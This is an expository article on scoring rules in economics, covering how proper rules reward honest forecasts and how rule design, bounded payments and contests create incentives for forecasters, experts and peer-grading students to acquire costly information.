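# Incentives to acquire costly information, not only to report it truthfully

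## Why honest reporting need not mean informed reporting

A scoring rule is a formula that pays or grades a forecaster based on the probability he stated and what then happened. Statisticians and economists have studied such formulas since the 1950s, at first with weather forecasters in mind. Most of that research is about which formulas make it best for a forecaster to state the probability he really believes. But forming an informed belief takes work, such as reading satellite images, running a survey or checking a student's proof, and a formula that rewards honesty may reward that work too little. If so, the forecaster does best to skip the work and truthfully report the little he already knew.

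Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert asks a forecaster for the probability of rain tomorrow, and he can spend an evening studying satellite images before he answers. Economists would call her the principal, the one who wants the information and sets the payment, and him the agent, the one who may gather the information and report it. The images are his signal, meaning evidence he can obtain at a cost. His belief is called his prior before he sees the images and his posterior afterwards. Events follow the order that *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) sets out for an investor and her analyst. The principal announces the scoring rule, the agent decides whether to acquire the signal, he reports a probability, and once both have seen the outcome she pays him according to the rule.

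The organiser sees the forecaster's report and the weather, but not how much work he did that evening. Economists call this moral hazard. She can't learn much about his work from the forecast, since a forecaster who has looked at nothing can say "75%" as easily as one who has studied every image. A single wet or dry day won't show whether he did the work either.

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled a short 1956 paper of his that split the problem of paying a weatherman into two parts. The client must motivate him to state his actual probabilities, and also to run, at his own cost, the experiments she would run if the decision and the costs were both hers. Theorists have mostly worked on the first part. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) still describe the literature on the second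 as sparse but growing.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Write r for the probability of rain the agent reports and q for the probability he believes. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let s(r, x) be his payment. At belief q, the report r earns him on average

q · s(r, 1) + (1 − q) · s(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if reporting r = q maximizes this average for every q, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word to a 1968 paper and the idea at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

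Some proper rules are useless. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant score is proper. A forecaster who collects 50 whatever he says has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to look at the images.

The best-known useful example is the quadratic rule, which goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. Liu and Saona write it as

s(r, x) = 100[1 − (r − x)²].

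A report of 0.75 pays 93.75 if it rains and 43.75 if it does not. If the agent believes the probability of rain is q and reports r, his average payment is 100[1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²]. His report affects only the last term, a penalty for the distance between his report and his belief. The rule is strictly proper because this penalty is zero only when he reports his true belief.

Good's logarithmic rule scores a reported probability of rain r as ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it stays dry. It is also strictly proper, but it is much harsher at the extremes. A forecaster who reports a zero chance of rain gets a score of minus infinity if it rains.

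Gneiting and Raftery also describe a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, the zero-one rule. It gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, 0 if it does not, and 0.5 if the forecaster reported exactly 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects the same score from reporting 0.9 as from reporting 0.7.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

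These rules look like separate inventions, but they share one construction, and the value of information under any of them follows from it.

If an agent reports 0.75 under the quadratic rule, his average payment is 93.75q + 43.75(1 − q), where q is his true belief. This is a straight line in q, and every other report has its own line. Under a proper rule, no report does better on average than the honest one, so an honest agent is always on the highest line at his own belief. The highest of a set of straight lines, traced across all beliefs, can only run straight or bend upwards. The honest agent's expected score is therefore convex in q, meaning that the chord between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

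Call this curve the expected score function, G. It gives the score an honest agent expects at each belief. For the quadratic rule above,

G(q) = 100[1 − q(1 − q)],

a U-shaped curve that stands at 100 when the agent is certain either way and at 75 when he thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. For the logarithmic rule G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the negative of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For the zero-one rule G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, two straight lines that meet at 0.5.

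The construction also runs the other way. Take any convex curve G, draw the tangent to it at the reported probability r, and pay the agent the height of that tangent at 1 if it rains and at 0 if it doesn't:

s(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

s(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

where G′(r) is the slope. (At a corner, any line through the corner that stays on or below the curve will serve as the tangent.) An agent with belief q who reports r then expects the height of that tangent at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so he can't expect more than G(q), and he gets exactly G(q) by reporting q. If the curve is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at one point only and the rule is strictly proper.

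So a principal who chooses a proper scoring rule is choosing a convex curve. According to Border, McCarthy stated the theorem without proof in 1956. L. J. Savage developed the representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version.

### The gain from information

If the forecaster skips the images, he reports his prior and expects G(prior). If he studies them, he will report whatever posterior he ends up with. He does not yet know which one that will be, so he expects the average of G over the possible posteriors. What the images add to his expected score, before he counts their cost, is

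gain from information = E[G(posterior)] − G(prior),

where E stands for the average over what the signal might reveal.

This gain is never negative, because a forecaster who has seen the images can still ignore them and report his prior, which would give him the same expected score as if he hadn't seen them. Geometrically, the possible posteriors must average to the prior (if he expected the images to raise his estimate, he should have raised it already), and the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at their mean.

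A signal can lower his expected score even when looking raises it on average. Suppose he starts with a 0.8 estimate of the probability of rain, and the images will either make him certain of rain, with probability 0.6, or lower his estimate to 0.5, with probability 0.4. Under the quadratic rule, he expects a score of 84 before looking. He expects 100 after conclusive images and 75 after inconclusive ones, for a weighted average of 90. Looking therefore gains him 6 points on average, though two times in five it leaves him less sure and expecting a lower score.

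*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states in a lemma that, under a strictly proper rule, extra information raises an agent's expected score unless it never changes the prediction. Under a rule that is merely proper, the gain can be zero. For example, a forecaster scored by the zero-one rule might believe the chance of rain is 0.8 and know that the images will move his belief to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. He will call rain more likely either way. His expected score is linear in his belief over this range, so it is 0.8 with or without the images, and he has no reason to look at them.

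A positive gain may still be too small to cover the cost of the information. For example, a forecaster scored by the quadratic rule might start with a prior of 0.5, which the images will move to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability.

| What the forecaster does | Expected score before cost |
|---|---|
| Skips the images, reports 0.5 | 75 |
| Skips the images, bluffs with 0.75 | 68.75 |
| Studies the images, reports 0.25 or 0.75 | 81.25 |

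The images are worth 81.25 − 75 = 6.25 to him, so he does the evening's work if it costs him less than that. If it costs more, he stays uninformed and honestly reports 0.5. The rule discourages bluffing, which would lose him 6.25 on average, but in this case it doesn't pay him enough to do the work.

For this rule, the gain is 100 times the variance of the posterior, which measures how widely the possible posteriors scatter around the prior. Images that revealed the outcome with certainty would give a gain of 25. If the principal instead uses the logarithmic rule multiplied by a scale b, the gain is b times the mutual information between signal and outcome, the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty. So b is what the principal pays per unit of information, a point made in the title of the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*. In the concert example,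 the images carry about 0.19 bits, and whether they are worth an evening depends on b.

The organiser may well benefit if the forecaster spends an evening studying the images. Suppose the concert earns her 200 in dry weather and loses her 200 in rain, while cancelling costs nothing. At a prior of 0.5, her expected profit from going ahead is zero. With the forecaster's help, she would go ahead only when the probability of rain is 0.25. That happens half the time and gives her an expected profit of 100, so she would expect 50 overall. If studying the images costs the forecaster 10, the work would create a surplus of 40 between them, but he won't do it under the current rule.

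### Calibrated and still useless

The idle forecaster can pass the usual check of his record, which is calibration, without looking at any evidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If he is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which he said 30%.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days in every 100, and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster well calibrated but "clearly useless", at least to anyone who already knows the long-run frequency. A colleague studies weather images before making her forecasts. On 20 of the 100 days she says 90%, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 she says 15%, and it rains on 12. She is exactly as well calibrated as he is, but anyone planning a concert should prefer her forecasts.

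A strictly proper rule does give the two forecasters different scores. Under the quadratic rule he averages 79 and she averages 88. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that the overall score under any strictly proper rule is the sum of two parts. One measures calibration and reaches its maximum only when the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The other, the average of the convex curve G over those frequencies, measures what they call refinement, which is roughly how far the forecasts sort the days into wet and dry. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the 9-point difference is entirely due to refinement. It is also the daily gain from information for a forecaster who starts each morning at 30%. If a day's study costs him more than 9 points, he will keep saying 30%, because studying would leave him worse off.

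The definition of refinement does not depend on any particular rule. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could reproduce the distribution of the second's forecasts by adding suitable random noise to the first's while keeping them calibrated. The colleague's forecasts pass this test against a constant 30%, as any calibrated forecasts do. DeGroot and Fienberg show that when the test holds, the more refined forecaster does at least as well on average under every convex curve, and hence under every proper rule. The size of the advantage depends on the rule, and it matters to a forecaster deciding whether to work.

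Raw scores also mislead when some forecasters face more predictable weather than others. The idle forecaster's 79 beats the 75 that his counterpart earned at a prior of 0.5 only because rain in his town is easier to predict, since neither did any work. Border mentions the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who forecasts days ahead with great accuracy because the weather in Los Angeles never changes. Meteorologists allow for this with skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast such as the long-run frequency. Skill scores are sensible for judging a record, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the usual ones are generally not proper even when the underlying rule is, so a principal who pays by them can weaken the incentive to report honestly. This problem shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

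### Larger payments and what stops them

Suppose again that the evening with the images costs the forecaster 10, against a gain of 6.25. If the organiser added 1,000 to every payment, the forecaster would expect 1,075 without the images and 1,081.25 with them. The difference would still be 6.25, because he gets the extra 1,000 whether he works or not.

Multiplying the payments does work. If the organiser doubles them, the gain from studying the images doubles to 12.50, which exceeds the forecaster's cost, so he studies them. The rule remains proper because doubling every payment doesn't change which report is best. Neyman and colleagues add that she can also subtract a constant. Suppose she pays 200[1 − (r − x)²] − 150. A forecaster who knows nothing and reports 0.5 then gets zero, while one who studies the images expects 12.50, only 2.50 more than his cost.

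If the principal could scale up payments without limit, any proper rule with a positive gain could be made to pay for any signal. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022), which looks for the rule with the largest gain, observes that this search is meaningful only if payments must stay within fixed bounds. It adds that the goal has to be the difference between the informed and the uninformed score, because a rule that pays everybody almost the maximum would come close to maximizing the informed score alone.

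The doubled rule can leave the forecaster owing a lot of money. If he says 75% and it doesn't rain, he must pay 62.50. McCarthy ran into the same difficulty when he proposed solving the second half of the weatherman problem by selling the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the prior odds. If the forecaster owned the concert, the images would be worth 50 to him, the same as to the organiser, and he would study them whenever she would want him to. The side bet moves money between wet and dry days but doesn't change this incentive, because it adds a linear function of his probability of rain to his expected score, and the average of that function over the posteriors equals its value at the prior. But an owner who holds the concert loses 200 if it rains, and McCarthy saw that full motivation may be impossible if the weatherman cannot afford to buy the business.

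Limited liability means that the agent cannot be made to pay, so payments never fall below zero. It rules out the subtraction of 150, and the forecaster then expects 162.50 from the doubled rule for work that cost him 10. The remaining 152.50 is his rent, the part of his pay that exceeds the cost of the work. Risk aversion, a preference for a sure payment over a gamble with the same average, can also lead the agent to report dishonestly. Liu and Saona point out that under the original quadratic rule an agent who believes 0.75 can guarantee himself 75 by reporting 0.5, and if he dislikes risk enough he will prefer that to a gamble worth 81.25 on average.

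Once payments have a floor and a ceiling, the principal can no longer induce more effort by scaling them up, and the shape of the curve G matters. Two strictly proper rules with the same highest and lowest payments can offer quite different gains for the same signal. If the principal knows the prior and the agent cares only about his average payment, the best rule is V-shaped, which amounts to a bet on which side of the prior the outcome falls. If she is unsure what the agent might learn, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the familiar quadratic and logarithmic rules are optimal under different scenarios.

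## A forecaster who can buy more data

The forecaster in the concert example chose only whether to spend the evening on the satellite images. Many forecasters can buy information in small pieces and stop when they like. A pollster can call one more household, and a weather service can run its computer model one more time. The payment rule then affects both whether the forecaster learns anything and how much he learns.

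Neyman and colleagues study this situation with a coin whose bias, the probability p that it lands heads, is initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The coin will be flipped once tomorrow, and the forecaster must state the probability of heads. Today he can flip it as often as he likes for c per flip. After n flips and k heads, his estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so it is 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after one flip that lands heads.

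Weather services work in much the same way. Since the 1990s meteorologists have run their models repeatedly, usually 5 to 100 times, from slightly different starting conditions. If 60% of the runs produce rain, they forecast a chance of about 60%. Each run is like another flip of the coin and takes about the same computer time. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, retells the model as a contract between a weather forecaster and a company. He makes the company's directors Martians because they must consider every chance of rain equally likely, and nobody who knew the Earth's weather would.

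Doubling the payments always makes the forecaster flip the coin more times, so Neyman and colleagues first put all rules on the same scale. They write R for the expected score function, the curve called G in the previous section. Under a normalised rule, a forecaster who knows nothing and reports 1/2 expects zero, and one who knows every coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average. Fixing the first value at zero limits how much the principal can subtract from scaled-up payments, because a forecaster who discovers that his coin is fair must not expect a loss.

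The normalised quadratic rule pays 3 − 12(r − x)², where r is the reported probability of heads and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its expected score function is R(p) = 12(p − 1/2)². The second derivative R″, which measures how sharply the curve bends, is 24 everywhere. A forecaster who reports 90% owes 6.72 if the coin lands tails.

### When the forecaster stops

Suppose he has made n flips and his estimate is q. As far as he can tell, the next flip will come up heads with probability q, which would raise his estimate by (1 − q)/(n + 3). Otherwise it will come up tails, which would lower his estimate by q/(n + 3). These moves average zero and have variance q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². The gain from information is about half of R″ times this variance (exactly half for the quadratic rule), so the next flip adds

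q(1 − q)R″(q) / [2(n + 3)²]

to his expected score. He buys the flip if this is more than c. After many flips his estimate q is close to the true bias p, and the 3 hardly matters next to n, so he stops at about

n ≈ √( p(1 − p)R″(p) / 2c ).

With the quadratic rule, a fair coin and a price of 0.0001, this is the square root of 0.25 × 24 / 0.0002, or about 173 flips. Keeping the 3 in the calculation gives 171, which is also the largest number of flips in the 100,000 runs that Neyman and colleagues simulated for this rule and price. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time gets only about 34 flips, because another flip will probably be heads and barely change the estimate.

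This forecaster looks only one flip ahead. He might do better by planning several flips together, but Neyman and colleagues prove that this barely increases the number of flips when c is small.

Clemen's earlier paper, *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (2002), treated scoring rules as contracts that reward expertise as well as honesty. In Clemen's model, as Liu and Saona describe it, the expert chooses his sample size before seeing any data. If the coin forecaster had to commit this way, n flips would earn him n/(n + 2) on average under the normalised quadratic rule. The first flip would raise that average by 1/3 and the hundredth by only about 0.0002. At a price of 0.0001 per flip, he would do best to buy about 139 flips, whatever the coin's bias. The simulated forecaster who decides as he goes makes 135 flips on average, and more on coins that turn out nearly fair.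 Noarov points out that Clemen lets the price vary from one observation to the next but does not prove which rules give the stronger incentive.

### Why halving the error takes sixteen times the stakes

After n flips the forecaster's estimate typically misses the bias by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Putting the stopping point in place of n turns this into the fourth root of 2c·p(1 − p)/R″(p). Averaging over all coins gives the main theorem of Neyman and colleagues. As c approaches zero, the average distance between forecast and bias approaches

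0.95 × c^(1/4) × Ind, where Ind = ∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/R″(x)]^(1/4) dx.

Ind is called the incentivization index. It depends only on the rule, and a lower index means a smaller error. It wasn't obvious that such a number would exist, because the ranking of two rules could have kept reversing as the price fell, with one rule better at 0.1, the other at 0.01, and the first again at 0.001.

The fourth root comes from two square roots. The forecaster's error falls with the square root of the number of flips, so he needs four times as many to halve it. The number he buys rises with only the square root of the payments, because the value of the next flip falls with the square of the number already made. After four times as many flips, the next one is worth a sixteenth as much, so the principal must multiply all her payments by 16 to make it worth buying. Dividing the price of a flip by 16 would have the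 same effect on him.

The forecaster's spending on flips only quadruples, so most of the extra money is rent, meaning payment beyond his costs. Most of the original payment was also rent, since at a price of 0.0001 per flip under the quadratic rule, he earns close to 1 on average and spends about 0.013 on flips. Charging him a fixed fee for the job would recover much of the difference, but he would then expect to lose money whenever the coin was nearly fair.

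### How much the choice of rule matters

The table compares four normalised rules. The spherical rule pays in proportion to r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) when the coin lands heads, and symmetrically for tails. The indices come from Neyman and colleagues, who also derive the best possible rule. The other columns follow from the formulas above, and the numbers of flips are calculated at a price of 0.0001 per flip.

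| Rule | Index | Error compared with the best | Stakes needed to match the best | Flips of a fair coin | Flips of a 99% coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.253 | – | 1 | 123 | 404 |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 | 3% more | 1.1 times | 161 | 161 |
| Quadratic | 0.279 | 10% more | 1.5 times | 173 | 34 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 17% more | 1.9 times | 184 | 22 |

If the principal only wants a decent forecast, she can pick any of these rules and lose little. The average error is 2.4 percentage points under the best rule and about 2.8 under the spherical rule. But a small difference in error here corresponds to a large difference in pay. To match the best rule's accuracy with the quadratic rule, the principal must raise the stakes by about half.

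Under the best rule, the forecaster buys most of the extra flips on lopsided coins, because rewarding effort there costs the principal least. If the principal bends the curve R near the middle, she also raises it at every more extreme belief, so she pays more on most coins. A bend close to 0 or 1 raises her payments only on the few coins that are even more lopsided.

This ranking depends on measuring error by its average size. A principal who minds a few large errors more than many small ones should prefer a flatter rule. Neyman and colleagues find that the logarithmic rule is nearly optimal when they average the fourth power of the error, and the quadratic rule is nearly optimal when they average the sixteenth. As the power grows without limit, only the worst errors count, and the best rule makes the typical error the same for every coin. Its payments hardly distinguish a report of 98% from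 one of 99%, but they distinguish 50% from 51% more sharply than those of the rule in the first row do.

A V-shaped rule, which is the best choice when the work is a single yes-or-no step, does badly with this forecaster. Its curve bends only at the prior, so he stops flipping the coin once he is fairly sure which side of 1/2 the bias lies on.

The theorem concerns very small prices but gives no threshold, so Neyman and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule and their own optimal rule at prices from 0.1 down to 0.00003. At 0.1, the forecaster makes two or three flips, and his error is 8% to 16% above the theorem's prediction. The optimal rule still does best, with an average error of 0.155, compared with 0.161 for the logarithmic rule and 0.162 for the quadratic. At 0.03, the logarithmic rule does slightly better than the optimal rule, with an error of 0.109 compared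 with 0.111. At 0.01 and below, the rules rank as predicted, and at 0.0001 every error is within 1% of the prediction.

*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) studies the same kind of learning but requires an honest forecaster's expected score to stay between 0 and 1 at every belief. Among the rules that meet this limit, it seeks the one that most rewards another flip in the worst case, whatever the forecaster has seen so far. As the number of flips grows, the logarithmic rule does best among all smooth rules. The table suggests that this is because p(1 − p)R″(p) is the same for every coin under the logarithmic rule, so the reward for another flip is never unusually low. The rule's penalties are unbounded, so it is allowed only because the limit applies to the expected score rather than to each actual score.

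### Experts whose costs the buyer does not know

The principal can rank rules by their index without knowing what a flip costs, but she can't tell how much accuracy her money will buy. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) includes this ignorance in its model. A planner asks an agent of unknown expertise to forecast the mean of an uncertain quantity. The agent can refine his forecast at a constant marginal cost per unit of precision, but the planner can verify neither the cost nor the precision. She wants to minimise the sum of her losses from inaccurate forecasts and her payments to him.

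Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The coin has the same cost structure, since each flip of a given coin adds the same amount of precision. If the planner charges the agent b times his squared error, and each unit of precision costs the agent k, the agent minimises b/precision + k × precision by choosing a precision of √(b/k), the same square root as in the coin model. An expert whose costs are four times as high therefore delivers half the precision under the same contract.

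The planner can respond by offering a menu of contracts, so that experts sort themselves by skill when they choose one, or by making several experts compete. Osband derives the best contracts with and without each device and finds that self-sorting tends to be much less valuable than competition. One likely reason is that a skilled expert with no rivals can always take the contract meant for a less skilled one, so the planner has to let him earn at least as much as he would under that contract. A rival with similar costs limits what he can ask for.

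*Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates* (Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) uses competition to buy an estimate, for example of tomorrow's temperature, with a set minimum precision. Each expert first reports what it would cost him to reach each level of precision, and the one with the lowest reported cost at the required level is hired. The principal then pays him by a strictly proper scoring rule, scaled so that an expert with the second-lowest reported costs would choose exactly the required precision and just break even. As in a second-price auction, the winner's own cost report does not affect his pay, so he has nothing to gain by misstating his costs.

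The winner will deliver more precision than the principal asked for, because the payments are scaled to the runner-up's higher cost. How much more depends on the rule. Suppose the principal requires a precision of 1, and each unit costs the winner 1 and would cost the runner-up 1.25. The formulas of Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the following results.

| Rule | Precision delivered | Expected payment |
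|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| Spherical | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Quadratic | 1.56 | 1.88 |

The principal in this model has no use for the extra precision, so the logarithmic rule suits her best. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found the same ranking when they simulated 2 to 20 competing experts with costs spread evenly between 1 and 2. Payments fell under every rule as more experts took part. Because the logarithmic rule can impose an unlimited penalty, they recommend a family of rules that limits the penalty while keeping average payments close to those of the logarithmic rule.

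The two stages depend on each other, and small changes can break the arrangement. If the principal raises the payments so that the winner can never lose money, an expert with high costs may gain by understating them to win the job. The principal also can't request less precision than she needs and count on the winner to exceed it, because her request would then depend on the winner's own reported costs, giving him a reason to misreport them. The experts' cost curves must not cross either, because an expert whose costs are lowest at the required precision but higher than others' beyond it might do better to lose the job than to win it.

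### A prize for coming close

A principal with a fixed budget may need only a single all-or-nothing payment. In Wu (2024), *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, the agent observes a quantity with some random error and chooses, at a cost, how small the error will typically be. The principal later sees the true quantity. She can't fine the agent, has no use for leftover money, and wants his observation to be as precise as possible. Wu shows that for most common kinds of error, she should pay the whole budget if the report falls within a set distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise.

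A cutoff prize is optimal for every cost function if and only if the elasticity of the error distribution, η(x) = −xφ′(x)/φ(x), never falls again after rising above 1. Here φ is the density of the error at a standard level of precision, and η(x) is the percentage by which that density falls when an error of size x grows by 1%. Normally distributed errors meet the condition because η(x) = x², which always rises. The uniform, logistic and Laplace distributions also meet it.

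The elasticity of an error determines how its likelihood changes when the agent makes his signal slightly more precise. Errors with an elasticity below 1 become more likely, while those above 1 become less likely, and their likelihood falls faster the higher the elasticity. Paying for errors with an elasticity below 1 therefore strengthens his incentive to improve the signal. If elasticity keeps rising with the size of the error, moving money from larger errors to smaller ones strengthens it further, until he is paid only when his report is within a certain distance of the truth.

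With normal errors, the best cutoff equals the standard deviation of the agent's final error, unless he would accept the job only with a wider cutoff. He therefore wins the prize at least 68% of the time. Suppose the budget is 100, the task is to estimate a temperature, and each unit of precision costs him 1. The principal should set the cutoff at about 0.2 degrees. The agent then buys 24 units of precision, which gives his error a standard deviation of about 0.2 degrees. His expected payment is 68.

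Quadrupling the budget halves both the best cutoff and the error. In the coin model, halving the error took sixteen times the stakes, with the same cost per observation. The prize does better because the principal can narrow the cutoff as her budget grows, which concentrates the reward on errors of the size that now matters. To do this, she has to know the agent's costs and see the quantity he was estimating. In the coin model, she sees one flip and never learns the bias.

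Wu also considers a principal who keeps whatever she doesn't pay out. If the agent cares only about his average pay, a cutoff prize can still be the cheapest way to buy a given precision. The condition on the errors is different, but normal errors also satisfy it.

### When the question changes the belief

Some researchers would prefer that the agent learn nothing before reporting. A political campaign may want to know what voters believe about a proposed project, because those beliefs will affect their votes. If it pays a sample of voters for accurate answers, some will read up on the project first. Their answers may be honest and accurate, but the campaign will misjudge the electorate because other voters haven't done that reading. *Robust scoring rules* (Tsakas 2020) describes the same problem in laboratory experiments. To explain a subject's choices by his beliefs, an experimenter needs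 to know what he believed when he chose. Tsakas quotes the economists Schotter and Trevino, who called this "a type of Heisenberg problem" because measuring a belief may change it.

Tsakas looks for what he calls robust scoring rules, which make it best to report truthfully and also best to learn nothing beforehand. They exist if the cost of learning is posterior-separable, which means that there is a convex curve K over beliefs, and any signal costs the average of K over the possible posteriors minus K at the prior. The gain from information has the same form, with the expected score function in place of K. So if K bends more sharply than the expected score function at every belief, every signal costs more than it adds to the expected score. A common choice for K is a multiple of negative entropy, which makes the cost proportional to the average reduction in uncertainty.

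The condition on costs is fairly tight, and Tsakas shows that small departures from it can leave no robust rule. The experimenter may also not know her subjects' costs, which probably differ. For these cases, Tsakas proves that if the experimenter shrinks the payments of any proper rule far enough, the reported belief will very probably be close to the one the subject would have held without them. The remaining chance of a larger distortion depends on how likely his costs are to lack the required form.

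Under the normalised quadratic rule, the coin's first flip is worth 1/3, so if a flip costs more than that, the forecaster makes no flips and reports 1/2. An experimenter who wants the forecaster to report without flipping can divide all the payments by a large enough number. In theory any positive payment still makes honest reporting best, but a subject with a fraction of a cent at stake may not think much about his answer.

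## Students who grade one another's work

In some university courses, students mark one another's homework. This saves staff time, and students learn from their classmates' mistakes if they read the work. But a student who knows that the class usually gets about 80% on a question can write 80% on every paper without reading any of them. The teacher therefore has to assess the students' marking too. One way is to have staff mark the same submissions and to score each student on how well they predicted the staff's marks.

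*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the quadratic rule had failed in practice to give students enough reason to put effort into peer grading. This problem led Li and colleagues to look for better scoring rules. The teacher can't raise the stakes, because peer grading counts for a fixed share of the course grade. We can therefore set the lowest possible score to 0 and the highest to 1. The student can only choose whether to read the submission, unlike the forecaster who could buy one coin flip after another.

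### The best rule for a single mark

Suppose staff mark an answer as right (x = 1) or wrong (x = 0). Before reading, the student's prior is the class average μ. After reading, he has a posterior r. The teacher wants the convex curve G that maximises

E[G(r)] − G(μ),

provided that every score the student might receive lies between 0 and 1.

Any curve that meets this condition can be replaced by two straight lines joining its points at 0, μ and 1. The lines lie on or above the old curve, so a student who has read the work expects at least as high a score as before, while one who hasn't still expects G(μ). The scores also stay within bounds, because the lines are no steeper than the old curve at its ends. The teacher therefore loses nothing by using a V-shaped curve with its tip at the class average.

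She should then make the V as sharp as she can. Let k be the difference between the slopes of its two arms. The student's gain from reading is k · E[max(r − μ, 0)], where the expectation is the average amount by which his posterior exceeds μ, counting zero whenever it doesn't. Each arm of the V corresponds to one report, "above average" or "below average". If the answer turns out to be right, the two reports earn scores that differ by k(1 − μ), and if it is wrong, they differ by kμ. Neither difference can be more than 1, so the largest possible k is 1/max(μ, 1 − μ), and the best possible gain is

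E[max(r − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ).

This is Li and colleagues' main result for a single mark, and it also covers partial marks between 0 and 1. To set the rule, the teacher needs to know the class average but not what reading the work might reveal.

If the class average is 0.8, the following scores give the best possible gain.

| Student's report | Score if the answer is right | Score if the answer is wrong |
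|---|---|---|
| "Above 0.8" | 0.625 | 0 |
| "Below 0.8" | 0.375 | 1 |

Under the V-shaped rule, a student who hasn't read the answer expects a score of 0.5 from either report. Suppose that reading would move his estimate to 0.75 or 0.85, with equal probability. He would then expect 0.531 in either case, a gain of about 0.031. Under the quadratic rule, 1 − (r − x)², he expects 0.84 if he doesn't read and 0.8425 if he does, a gain of 0.0025. If peer grading is worth ten points in the course, reading raises his expected grade by about 0.31 points under the V-shaped rule and 0.025 points under the quadratic rule.

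The V-shaped rule has a much smaller advantage when reading is very informative. If the student would find out for certain whether the answer is right, he gains 0.20 under the V-shaped rule and 0.16 under the quadratic.

### When the teacher does not know the class average

Under both rules, the slope of the curve can rise by at most 2 from one end to the other, or some score would fall outside the bounds. The V-shaped rule puts the whole rise at the class average, while the quadratic rule spreads a rise of 2 evenly over all beliefs. If the average is 0.5 and reading moves the student's estimate up or down by c, he gains c under the V-shaped rule but only c² under the quadratic. When c is 0.01, his gain is a hundred times as large under the V-shaped rule. Li and colleagues prove that whenever the best rule would give a gain of c, the quadratic rule gives at least c².

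A teacher who must choose a rule before she knows the class average can't do much better than the quadratic rule. Consider the case where reading will move the student's estimate up or down by d, with equal probability. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into stretches of width 2d, the slope must rise by 4d or less in at least one of them, because it rises by at most 2 over the whole range. A student whose prior lies in the middle of that stretch gains at most 2d², compared with d² under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues prove a general bound of 32c² for signals of every kind.

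The teacher can estimate the average from work that staff have already marked. Li and colleagues show that placing the tip ε away from the true average reduces the gain by at most 3ε. They regard this loss as negligible once the sample is large enough, but it matters when the student learns little from reading. In the example with posteriors of 0.75 and 0.85, a tip at 0.76 cuts the gain from 0.031 to 0.007. A tip at 0.75 or lower cuts it to zero, because the student would then say "above" whatever he found. A student who will learn the truth for certain still gains 0.20 with the tip at 0.76. For right-or-wrong answers with an average of 0.8, the teacher needs about 1,600 marked answers to bring the standard error of her estimate down to 0.01.

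Chen and Yu apply their worst-case test to a designer who knows only a set of possibilities for what the agent might learn. If every possibility has the same prior, the V-shaped rule with its tip at that prior is still best. If the priors differ, the best rule can have several corners. The latest version of their paper gives efficient ways to compute such rules and compares them in simulations with familiar rules.

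In these simulations the prior ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. The signal shows the true outcome with probability ρ and is otherwise a random draw, and the agent can't tell which it has received. The table gives the smallest gain across all these priors. As with the coin flips, only an honest agent's expected score has to stay between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Smallest gain, ρ = 0.25 | Smallest gain, ρ = 0.025 |
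|---|---|---|
| Computed rule with many corners | 0.0149 | 0.00006 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0094 | 0.00028 |
| Quadratic | 0.0024 | 0.00002 |
| V-shaped, tip at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The V-shaped rule gives the largest gain for priors near 0.5 but none for priors above about 0.7 or below about 0.3. The computed rule has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Chen and Yu built it for about 50 evenly spaced priors and tested it on a much finer grid. When the signal is weak, an agent whose prior lies between two corners gains almost nothing, and the logarithmic rule does nearly five times as well in the worst case. But a teacher can't use the logarithmic rule as it stands because its penalties are unlimited. If she has little idea of the class average, the quadratic rule is a sensible choice.

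### What a report of "above" or "below" leaves out

The V-shaped rule gives the student a reason to read, but hardly any reason to report his exact belief. A student who thinks an answer has a 0.81 chance of being right and one who thinks it has a 0.99 chance both say "above" and receive the same score for the same outcome. Like the zero-one rule, the V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper.

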